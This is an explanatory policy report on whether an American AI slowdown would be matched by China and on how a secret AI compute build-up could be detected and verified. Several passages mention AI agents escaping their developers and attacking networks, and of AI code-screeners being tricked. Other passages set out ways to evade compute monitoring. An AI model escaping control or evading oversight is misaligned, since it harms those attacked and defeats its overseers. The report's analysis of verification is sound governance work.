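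But Bessent has also said that China is "probably many years behind" in making AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, Chinese companies might catch up with a paused American industry but would struggle to get ahead of it, because building a model stronger than any existing one usually takes more computing power than imitating one. The United States would then have some time to notice that China was catching up and resume development.

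### Whether Chinese progress depends on American models

Some people think the United States could slow China without its consent. *America First*, a newsletter essay, considers the possibility that Chinese companies advance largely by distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies stopped releasing stronger models, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distillation after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July.

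How much an American slowdown would slow China depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Suppose China is nine months behind, the United States stops completely, and copying ends at once. China would need about 11 months to catch up if copying had supplied one fifth of its progress, 18 months if it had supplied half, and 45 months if it had supplied four fifths.

The real times would be shorter because Chinese companies, like the follower in Gan's two-country model, could keep learning from American models that were already public.

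Nobody has a reliable figure for the real share. *America First* describes its case as speculation and calls for measurement. It also notes that Chinese companies invented several techniques that American ones now use, so they would keep making some progress on their own.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that could be identified, and China about 15 percent. The survey was incomplete and is now more than a year and a half old. A company short of chips has less computing power to spare for failed experiments, and copying helps it avoid some of them, so China's chip shortage makes dependence on American models more plausible. But the shortage has not kept China far behind. A JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi placed Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, close to the American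 frontier.

The outcome also depends on what American companies slow down. If they kept training but withheld new models from the public, Chinese companies would lose material to copy and the American companies would keep their lead. But they would still be running their most dangerous systems internally, where the accidents of summer 2026 began. If they trained more slowly but released every model, Chinese companies could copy as before.

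Even if the follower argument is right, a slower China would not be reciprocating, because its companies would still be going as fast as they could. They would also have a strong reason to learn to do without American models.

### What Chinese officials have said

Amodei's September essay got a hostile reception in China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

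These critics had some reason to be suspicious, because the same essay warned of the dangers of a Chinese lead and called for the American government to keep restricting chips. So their replies are weak evidence of how China would respond to an American slowdown that came without such demands.

Others in China object to any slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". He wanted rules that make AI trustworthy rather than rules that hold it back (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

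Chinese officials take some of the dangers seriously. In July President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control". The latest governance framework from China's internet regulator recognises the risk of losing control of AI. On 3 November the government's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards might delay an unsafe model without slowing the whole field.

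The strongest warning came the same month from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is not policy, but it makes it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have never heard the argument for slowing down.

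Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that Americans misread China's AI debate. Americans argue about safety and speed, while Chinese officials mostly weigh speed against the party's control of information and society. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with hostile forces using fake videos to cause unrest. His remedies included stronger party leadership and more domestic technology, but not slower development. The government wants more than 90 percent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030.

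### What Chinese companies have done

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Seoul safety commitments in 2024. Other Chinese companies later joined a domestic pledge coordinated by an industry alliance. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks but does not publish the results.

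These measures resemble the American companies' frameworks, and neither has required anyone to train more slowly. According to Lee, a Chinese developer usually has more reason to worry about a model producing politically forbidden content than about a future catastrophe.

If China answered American restraint, it might do so by limiting releases. Moonshot and other Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run a model. A company cannot recall weights after people have downloaded them, so withholding them would give up real influence and make the world somewhat safer. The Center for American Progress reports that some experts interpreted Xi's July speech as a sign that China might restrict such releases if they became a security problem. American officials who looked only for slower training could miss this kind of match.

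### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause first and then negotiate. This would answer Ma's complaint directly, because American companies would no longer be pushing ahead while asking others to slow down.

China has also hinted that it wants to see American rules bind American companies. According to the Center for American Progress, a post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks set out two conditions. The two governments should distinguish real security threats from technological competition, and the United States should show that its rules are equally effective against its own companies, for instance through outside audits.

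The United States had already partly met the second condition. By September it had a voluntary testing framework that worked much like a licensing system. It had kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit a release, while exempting Chinese models whose weights were public. None of this led China to slow down. But the government kept the framework's terms secret, so Chinese officials had little evidence of how strictly it applied them. A public pause that outsiders could check would be a better test of the AI Futures Project's idea.

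If the talks failed, Lifland would have the United States resume development and also try to slow China. This gives China a reason to negotiate, because it could not refuse and then race undisturbed. It also makes the pause look less generous. The United States would have to judge China's intentions before the American lead ran out.

### Export controls as leverage

The United States could instead try to make racing less attractive before it offers any restraint. In his essay, Amodei asked it not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He mainly wanted to preserve the American lead, but these controls could also serve as leverage.

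In the bargaining model, controls lower what China gains by building while the United States holds back. If that payoff (T) falls from 5 to 3, China no longer prefers building alone to joint restraint. But it will hold back only if it is at least two thirds sure that American restraint is real.

Controls may also reduce that confidence. A government that wanted to keep China weak forever would impose the same restrictions as one that wanted a fair agreement, so they do little to reassure China. If controls reduced China's confidence from 70 to 50 percent, China would build despite having less to gain. Chinese state media called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook", which suggests this effect is real, though they might also have attacked an American proposal without chip controls.

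Controls work as leverage only if the United States would relax them in return for something. Permanent controls may hold China back, but they give it no reason to slow down voluntarily. China seems to want relief. After the May summit, CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged that China was trying to forestall new controls. But on 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent spoke of keeping "proper chip restrictions" in place and did not offer to lift them if China slowed down.

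This leverage may also weaken over time. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy under licence, but Bessent said there had been few orders because China was building its own chip industry. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argue that tighter controls will only spur Chinese companies on. If they are right, the United States has more to trade now than it will in a few years.

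### The summits and the incident channel

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and planned a fourth meeting in December.

| Meeting | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | Plans for government talks on AI |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | According to Bessent, agreement that humans must be involved in major military actions |
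| Miami, mid-December (planned) | None yet |

Neither government agreed to slow down. Before the September meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

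The incident channel is modest but useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese network, China could mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning might prevent retaliation, if the company noticed and told its government in time. The Center for American Progress, which had recommended such a "red phone", concedes that the two countries have a mixed record of using their existing hotlines.

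The new dialogue could do more. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two governments that test for the same dangers would find it easier to agree on when a model is too dangerous to release. They have not yet agreed on what to call the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the American statement in September called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese one called them an "AI Dialogue".

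The two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting also differ. Bessent called the understanding on military AI a major achievement, and it would go further than the earlier pledge on nuclear weapons. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the report from China's state news agency, mentions only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. China may have agreed to less than Bessent described, or it may have chosen to emphasise something else.

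### Why American restraint is hard to believe

China might hesitate to slow down because it fears what the United States would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest) examines the extreme case, in which the United States must keep rivals from attacking first by convincing them that it would not use an overwhelming advantage to threaten their survival.

| American act | How it might reassure a rival | Why the rival might still doubt it |
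|---|---|---|
| Promise publicly to respect other countries' survival | Breaking the promise would damage America's reputation | A dominant country might no longer need a good reputation |
| Spend heavily on a gesture of goodwill | The expense shows that it takes the matter seriously | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid an attack while it grew stronger |
| Place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it breaks its word | Keeping the promise becomes profitable | The assets may be worth little compared with what AI could bring |
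| Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave | The models would be less likely to help with an attack | Developers cannot reliably control models, and could change the documents |
| Build models without the most threatening capabilities | The United States would lack the means | Ordinary research models could still help to invent weapons |

Two problems affect most of these acts. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem", is that today's penalties may look trivial to a far stronger United States. The second, which they call the "type shift problem", is that American intentions may change.

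Escrow and limits on the models themselves avoid some of these problems because they do not depend on reputation. But nobody has used escrow on anything like this scale. A rival would also have to confirm that known American models were safe and that no secret ones existed. Hardware to enforce limits on models may take several years to develop. And because AI helps build its successors, a limit on one model would have to carry over to the next.

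Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme conditions. A rival may doubt that AI can provide such an advantage, or that the United States will be the one to get it. Several weak measures together might then reassure the rival enough to decide against a war. Getting China to slow its own development would probably take more, because China would have to give up something valuable rather than just refrain from attacking.

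They also cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, a pause by one company may not reassure them while the American president talks of winning. A slowdown that the American government required would be more convincing.

### Which game the two governments think they are playing

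Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". That fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which a government would rather lead than share restraint. Bessent's claim that the United States can't pause because China won't sounds more like an assurance problem, but one where wrongly trusting China would be ruinous. If the payoff for holding back alone (S) were −20 instead of 0, the United States would have to be 96 percent sure of China's restraint, rather than 67 percent, before holding back. No existing verification method could provide that much confidence.

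Gao's remark suggests a third possibility, that China would rather have both countries build than have both hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock. No American signal, however convincing, could then persuade China to match American restraint, because China would not want both countries to hold back. Trump's claim that both governments wanted to leave AI alone also describes a deadlock.

Any of these games could change if a government believed that humans might lose control of AI. Suppose a government starts with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but comes to expect that powerful AI will harm both countries, lowering each country's payoff by 2 points if one builds it and by 3 if both do.

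| Outcome for this government | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both build | 2 | −1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −2 |

Joint restraint is now the best outcome, and the government will hold back if it is at least 50 percent sure that the other government will. But if it expects the other to build, it still does better by building too, because holding back would avoid only a third of the danger. Fear of losing control can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance problem without persuading either country to stop first.

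The two governments may also fear different things. The Center for American Progress thinks that Chinese leaders probably see a rushed American model as the greatest danger and that they believe they can manage their own companies. If so, an American slowdown would remove most of the risk that worries them and leave them with little reason to slow down themselves, unless they came to believe that Chinese models could escape control too.

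On present evidence, China would probably ignore a short American slowdown, and its companies would gain little from it. A slowdown longer than America's lead over China would be much riskier, unless Chinese leaders had changed their minds about the danger of AI by then.

The United States may influence that judgement more by sharing evidence than by slowing down. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks honestly showing China what American companies have observed would be "a huge way to influence" it. The Center for American Progress suggests giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on the attack on Hugging Face, with time for questions.

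It also proposes that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, and argues that the United States could benefit from doing so alone. A Chinese company that used this research and gave nothing back would still make its models safer for everyone. The risk is that some of the published research would also help China compete, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is a better product and a better weapon.

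## Could a secret AI build-up be detected?

Slowing down first is less risky for a country that expects to detect a rival secretly using the time to overtake it. Secrecy matters only if the rival claims to be slowing down too, because a rival that races openly has nothing to hide.

How much the rival would have to hide depends on what it promised. If it promised not to train stronger models, it would have to conceal thousands of AI chips running for months, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls large-scale computing. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. If the rival promised to stop improving its algorithms, it would have far less to conceal.

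Researchers measure hidden computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia that cost about $30,000 in 2025.

### The outward signs

Chip purchases are a good place to start looking because so few companies supply the industry. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest.

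Buyers can hide purchases through middlemen. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The middle estimate of 660,000 would provide about a third of China's computing power. Investigators can evidently learn that chips have reached a country without learning which buildings they are in.

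Building a large data centre is harder to hide. The biggest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so satellites have many chances to photograph them. Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more. But some governments deliberately under-report their computing projects, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes, and public information is particularly limited for China. A government could also build underground, where agencies might detect the digging but be unable to tell a data centre from any other bunker, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

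Power and cooling equipment give away a large site but not a small one.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | Appearance from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 130 MW | Large cooling towers or chiller plants | Conspicuous unless someone disguises it |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Odd for a building of only 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
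| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container |

In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A single test can't establish the smallest site an intelligence agency could find. Electricity records might help because data centres draw nearly constant power, but so do cryptocurrency mines. A hostile government also would not hand over its utilities' records, and it might generate the power itself. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough for 100,000 H100s. Each year, chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continues, computing that now needs 130 megawatts will need only about 10 in five to six years.

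Staff movements could reveal a project because few people can advance frontier AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Intelligence agencies could watch for a group of these researchers changing jobs or moving to the same remote town. But a government could leave its researchers at their usual companies and change only what they work on, much as Biopreparat concealed weapons work within a civilian industry.

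A released product shows what its developer could do some months earlier, and a rival that wants to surprise others would not release one. An accident might reveal more. If an AI agent escaped and attacked a foreign company, investigators could discover that its developer had a stronger model than it had admitted, just as the anthrax deaths drew attention to Sverdlovsk.

The chance of a leak depends largely on how many people know. Suppose each person has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing the project in any year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the chance of a leak within a year is about 5 percent. With 500 it is 39 percent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 percent. The Soviet Union kept its violation unproven for about 18 years partly by telling most of the program's staff very little.

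### How large a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, but could not rule out a disguised site of 10,000 to 100,000, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much computing power China could secretly acquire under Plan A, its scenario, published in July 2026, of a verified agreement between the United States and China to control the pace of AI. According to a passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation" if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection, according to one reply there.

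At the H100's power needs, 1.5 million chips would draw about 2,000 megawatts, far more than a country could hide at a single site. A country that kept every site below 10 megawatts would need about 200 of them. Newer chips would reduce that number, but dozens of secret sites would still need builders, electricians and guards, any of whom might talk.

A hidden project of this size would also be slow. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The Plan A team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

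The estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four, when inspectors would be looking for something that resembles a supermarket. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress. Algorithms, unlike chips, can also spread to a covert project, so Plan A restricts algorithmic research much more tightly than the growth of computing power.

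### Activities that leave few traces

Algorithmic research needs little equipment. According to Scher, developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a rival would eventually need a bigger site to test which of its ideas work at scale. It could run the small experiments throughout a pause and leave the large ones, which are easier to detect, until the end, when other countries would have little time to react.

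AI systems that do research make a build-up easier to hide. Copying one takes moments, and a project that relied on them would employ fewer people who could defect. Scher notes that inspectors could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections than if they monitored people. Inspectors would still have to know where the systems were running.

A model that its developer uses only internally is also very hard for outsiders to detect, so Anthropic's pause on general releases is much easier to confirm than its delay in pretraining.

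The largest opportunity for cheating may be in known data centres. A government could switch chips from serving customers to training a forbidden model without buying or building anything. Biology has the same problem. The Soviet Union kept civilian plants ready to switch to weapons production. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI telling readers of its database that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not show who uses it or how much.

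Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that bringing America's existing computing power under one organisation would move the growth of training runs forward by about a year. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, compares restrained computing power to "dry tinder", because a government could quickly redirect it if the rules broke down. Customers might notice a large diversion if their AI services became slow or scarce, but an ordinary chip shortage could have the same effect.

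### Ways of checking, and which of them exist

Outsiders would therefore have to check that no large group of chips is missing from the list and that the chips on it are doing what their owners say. Most of the tools for the first check are old, but many of those for the second exist only as proposals.

| Method | What it could show | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites, spies and intercepted messages | Large undeclared sites | In use |
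| Chip registry and location checks | Where each chip is | Proposed; sales records and export licences cover part of it |
| Inspections of data centres | Which chips are there and how they are connected | Proposed; the United States and China have no agreement that allows them |
| Monitoring built into chips | What each chip has been doing | Basic security features on sale; reliable monitoring still in research |
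| Network taps and power sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the activity | Designs and early development |
| Declared training runs that inspectors repeat in part | Whether a model came from the training its owner described | Research methods with known gaps |
| Embedded evaluators | What one company does inside its known operations | Beginning at a few American companies |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Secret sites and false declarations | Established in other fields; no international scheme for AI |

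It may be longest before the chip-based methods can be trusted. Many AI chips already have security features that could help log their activity, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around both these features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Location checks also depend on the chips' owner agreeing to install the software.

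*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a network tap on every data cable into and out of a data centre. For each piece of data that passes, the tap computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the data. An auditor keeps the codes but doesn't see the data. Later, the auditor can pick some codes and demand the original data, which the owner sends to a secure facility for checking. The owner can't substitute harmless data, because its codes wouldn't match.

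*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the amount of computing used to train a model, will probably not be enough to verify a developer's declarations. A developer might also split a large training run into pieces that each fall below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud companies could probably detect this among their customers. Detection would be harder if the data centre's owner were doing the splitting.

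Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests copying it and adding asylum for the informant's family. A reward would mean little to a Chinese engineer who could not leave the country.

None of these methods has to be perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a cheat has to evade every check to stay hidden. Five independent checks that each had a 20 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 67 percent chance. That figure assumes the checks are independent, but a government that controlled the police, the utilities and the press could weaken several at once.

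### The superintelligence agreement of 2025

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would use most of these methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halted progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

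Intelligence agencies and police would first locate existing chips from sales records, power use, informants and surprise inspections. Owners could not keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips and would track new ones from the factory. To enforce the limits on research, coalition members would interview scientists and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on an agreed list, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

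A rough calculation, based on the assumption that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, shows how much depends on finding the chips.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9½ months |

A site of 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could break the 10²⁴ limit in a month. Breaking the limit of 10²⁷ that two other proposals use would take either a very conspicuous site or a very long time. The higher limit is much easier to verify but permits much stronger models. Scher and colleagues prefer the lower one because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

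They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but concede that secret state projects could defeat it and that governments were unwilling to sign it. In 2026 the Institute for Progress was still recommending that the United States use its new AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

### What embedded evaluators can establish

Evaluators embedded in AI companies could start work without a treaty. In Amodei's plan, they would report incidents and assess both how a company trains its models and the finished models. He calls them the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

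An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a supposedly postponed training run had begun, what the reassigned staff were working on, and whether the company was using a stronger model than it sold. The evaluator could also compare the company's records of completed work with the number of chips it rents, to look for computing power that nobody had accounted for.

Evaluators can't find a site the company hasn't told them about. They may also struggle to follow research by thousands of AI agents, which could produce more code in a day than a small team could read in a year. Scher suggests having AI screen the code, but inspectors would then have to make sure the screening happened every time and nobody had tricked the AI doing it.

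A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also make them leave. American nuclear plants can't do this, because the regulator has stationed its own inspectors at every plant since 1978. A good report from an evaluator at Anthropic would also provide no evidence about a government project elsewhere. Chinese officials would have to trust the evaluator too, and they would be more likely to if China had helped choose the person. But American companies would then worry about what that person might learn and pass on.

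### Inspectors and secrets

Inspecting AI companies creates a severe form of the conflict between transparency and security, because much of an AI company's lead is information. Unlike an inspector at a missile base, an inspector who understands a new training method can leave with the thing being inspected. If a follower depends on the leader's knowledge as heavily as in Gan's model of two countries, an inspection that leaked information could speed up the rival it was meant to restrain. A full list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them.

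Engineers are trying to build tools that let inspectors confirm a fact without seeing the underlying information, such as network taps that store only codes. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could report how much computing a training run used, or allow outside tests of a model, without revealing the model. Each country would still have to trust that the other had not hidden a back door in the monitoring device. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Plan A's supposedly trustless system depends on trust in the initial declarations, the equipment and the inspectors, and on each side's willingness not to use inspections for spying.

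Cost is a smaller obstacle. In their account of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial equipment would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

### Detection time and the length of a lead

Even a reliable detection system could be too slow, because a country that has paused has to notice the violation, agree on what the evidence means and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. In Gan's model, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops alone. But if both stop while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and needs less time.

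This illustrative example combines Gan's catch-up times with three assumptions: agencies take five months to notice a secret build-up, governments take two months to agree on a response, and companies take six weeks to restart. These three delays total 8.5 months.

| When the follower starts to cheat | Time it needs to catch up | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the pause | 12 months | The leader restarts with 3.5 months to spare |
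| After 12 months | 8.6 months | The leader restarts with about three days to spare |
| After 24 months | 5.7 months | The follower overtakes nearly three months before the leader restarts |

By the end of the second year, agencies would have to notice a secret build-up within about two months instead of five. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and the same response would never be fast enough. Competing American companies are closer to equal in computing power than the United States and China are.

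These catch-up times assume that the follower runs its whole national programme in secret. A project with 1 percent of the world's chips would be far slower, and the new buildings needed for one large enough to catch up within a year would be hard to hide. The most dangerous violation is therefore probably a sudden diversion of chips in known data centres, which inspectors and monitoring equipment would be better at detecting than satellites. A leader that is overtaken may still recover. In Gan's model, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats from the start still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower's research is slow once it has nobody to learn from. The delay is disastrous only if a country can use a temporary lead to do lasting harm.

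A rival may also hold back because it doesn't know when it will be caught. With the payoffs Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of detection before it catches up is enough to make cheating no better than complying. That would deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but one that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of catching up undetected. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would require monitoring that uncovers violations about six times as fast, in roughly five months on average instead of 31.
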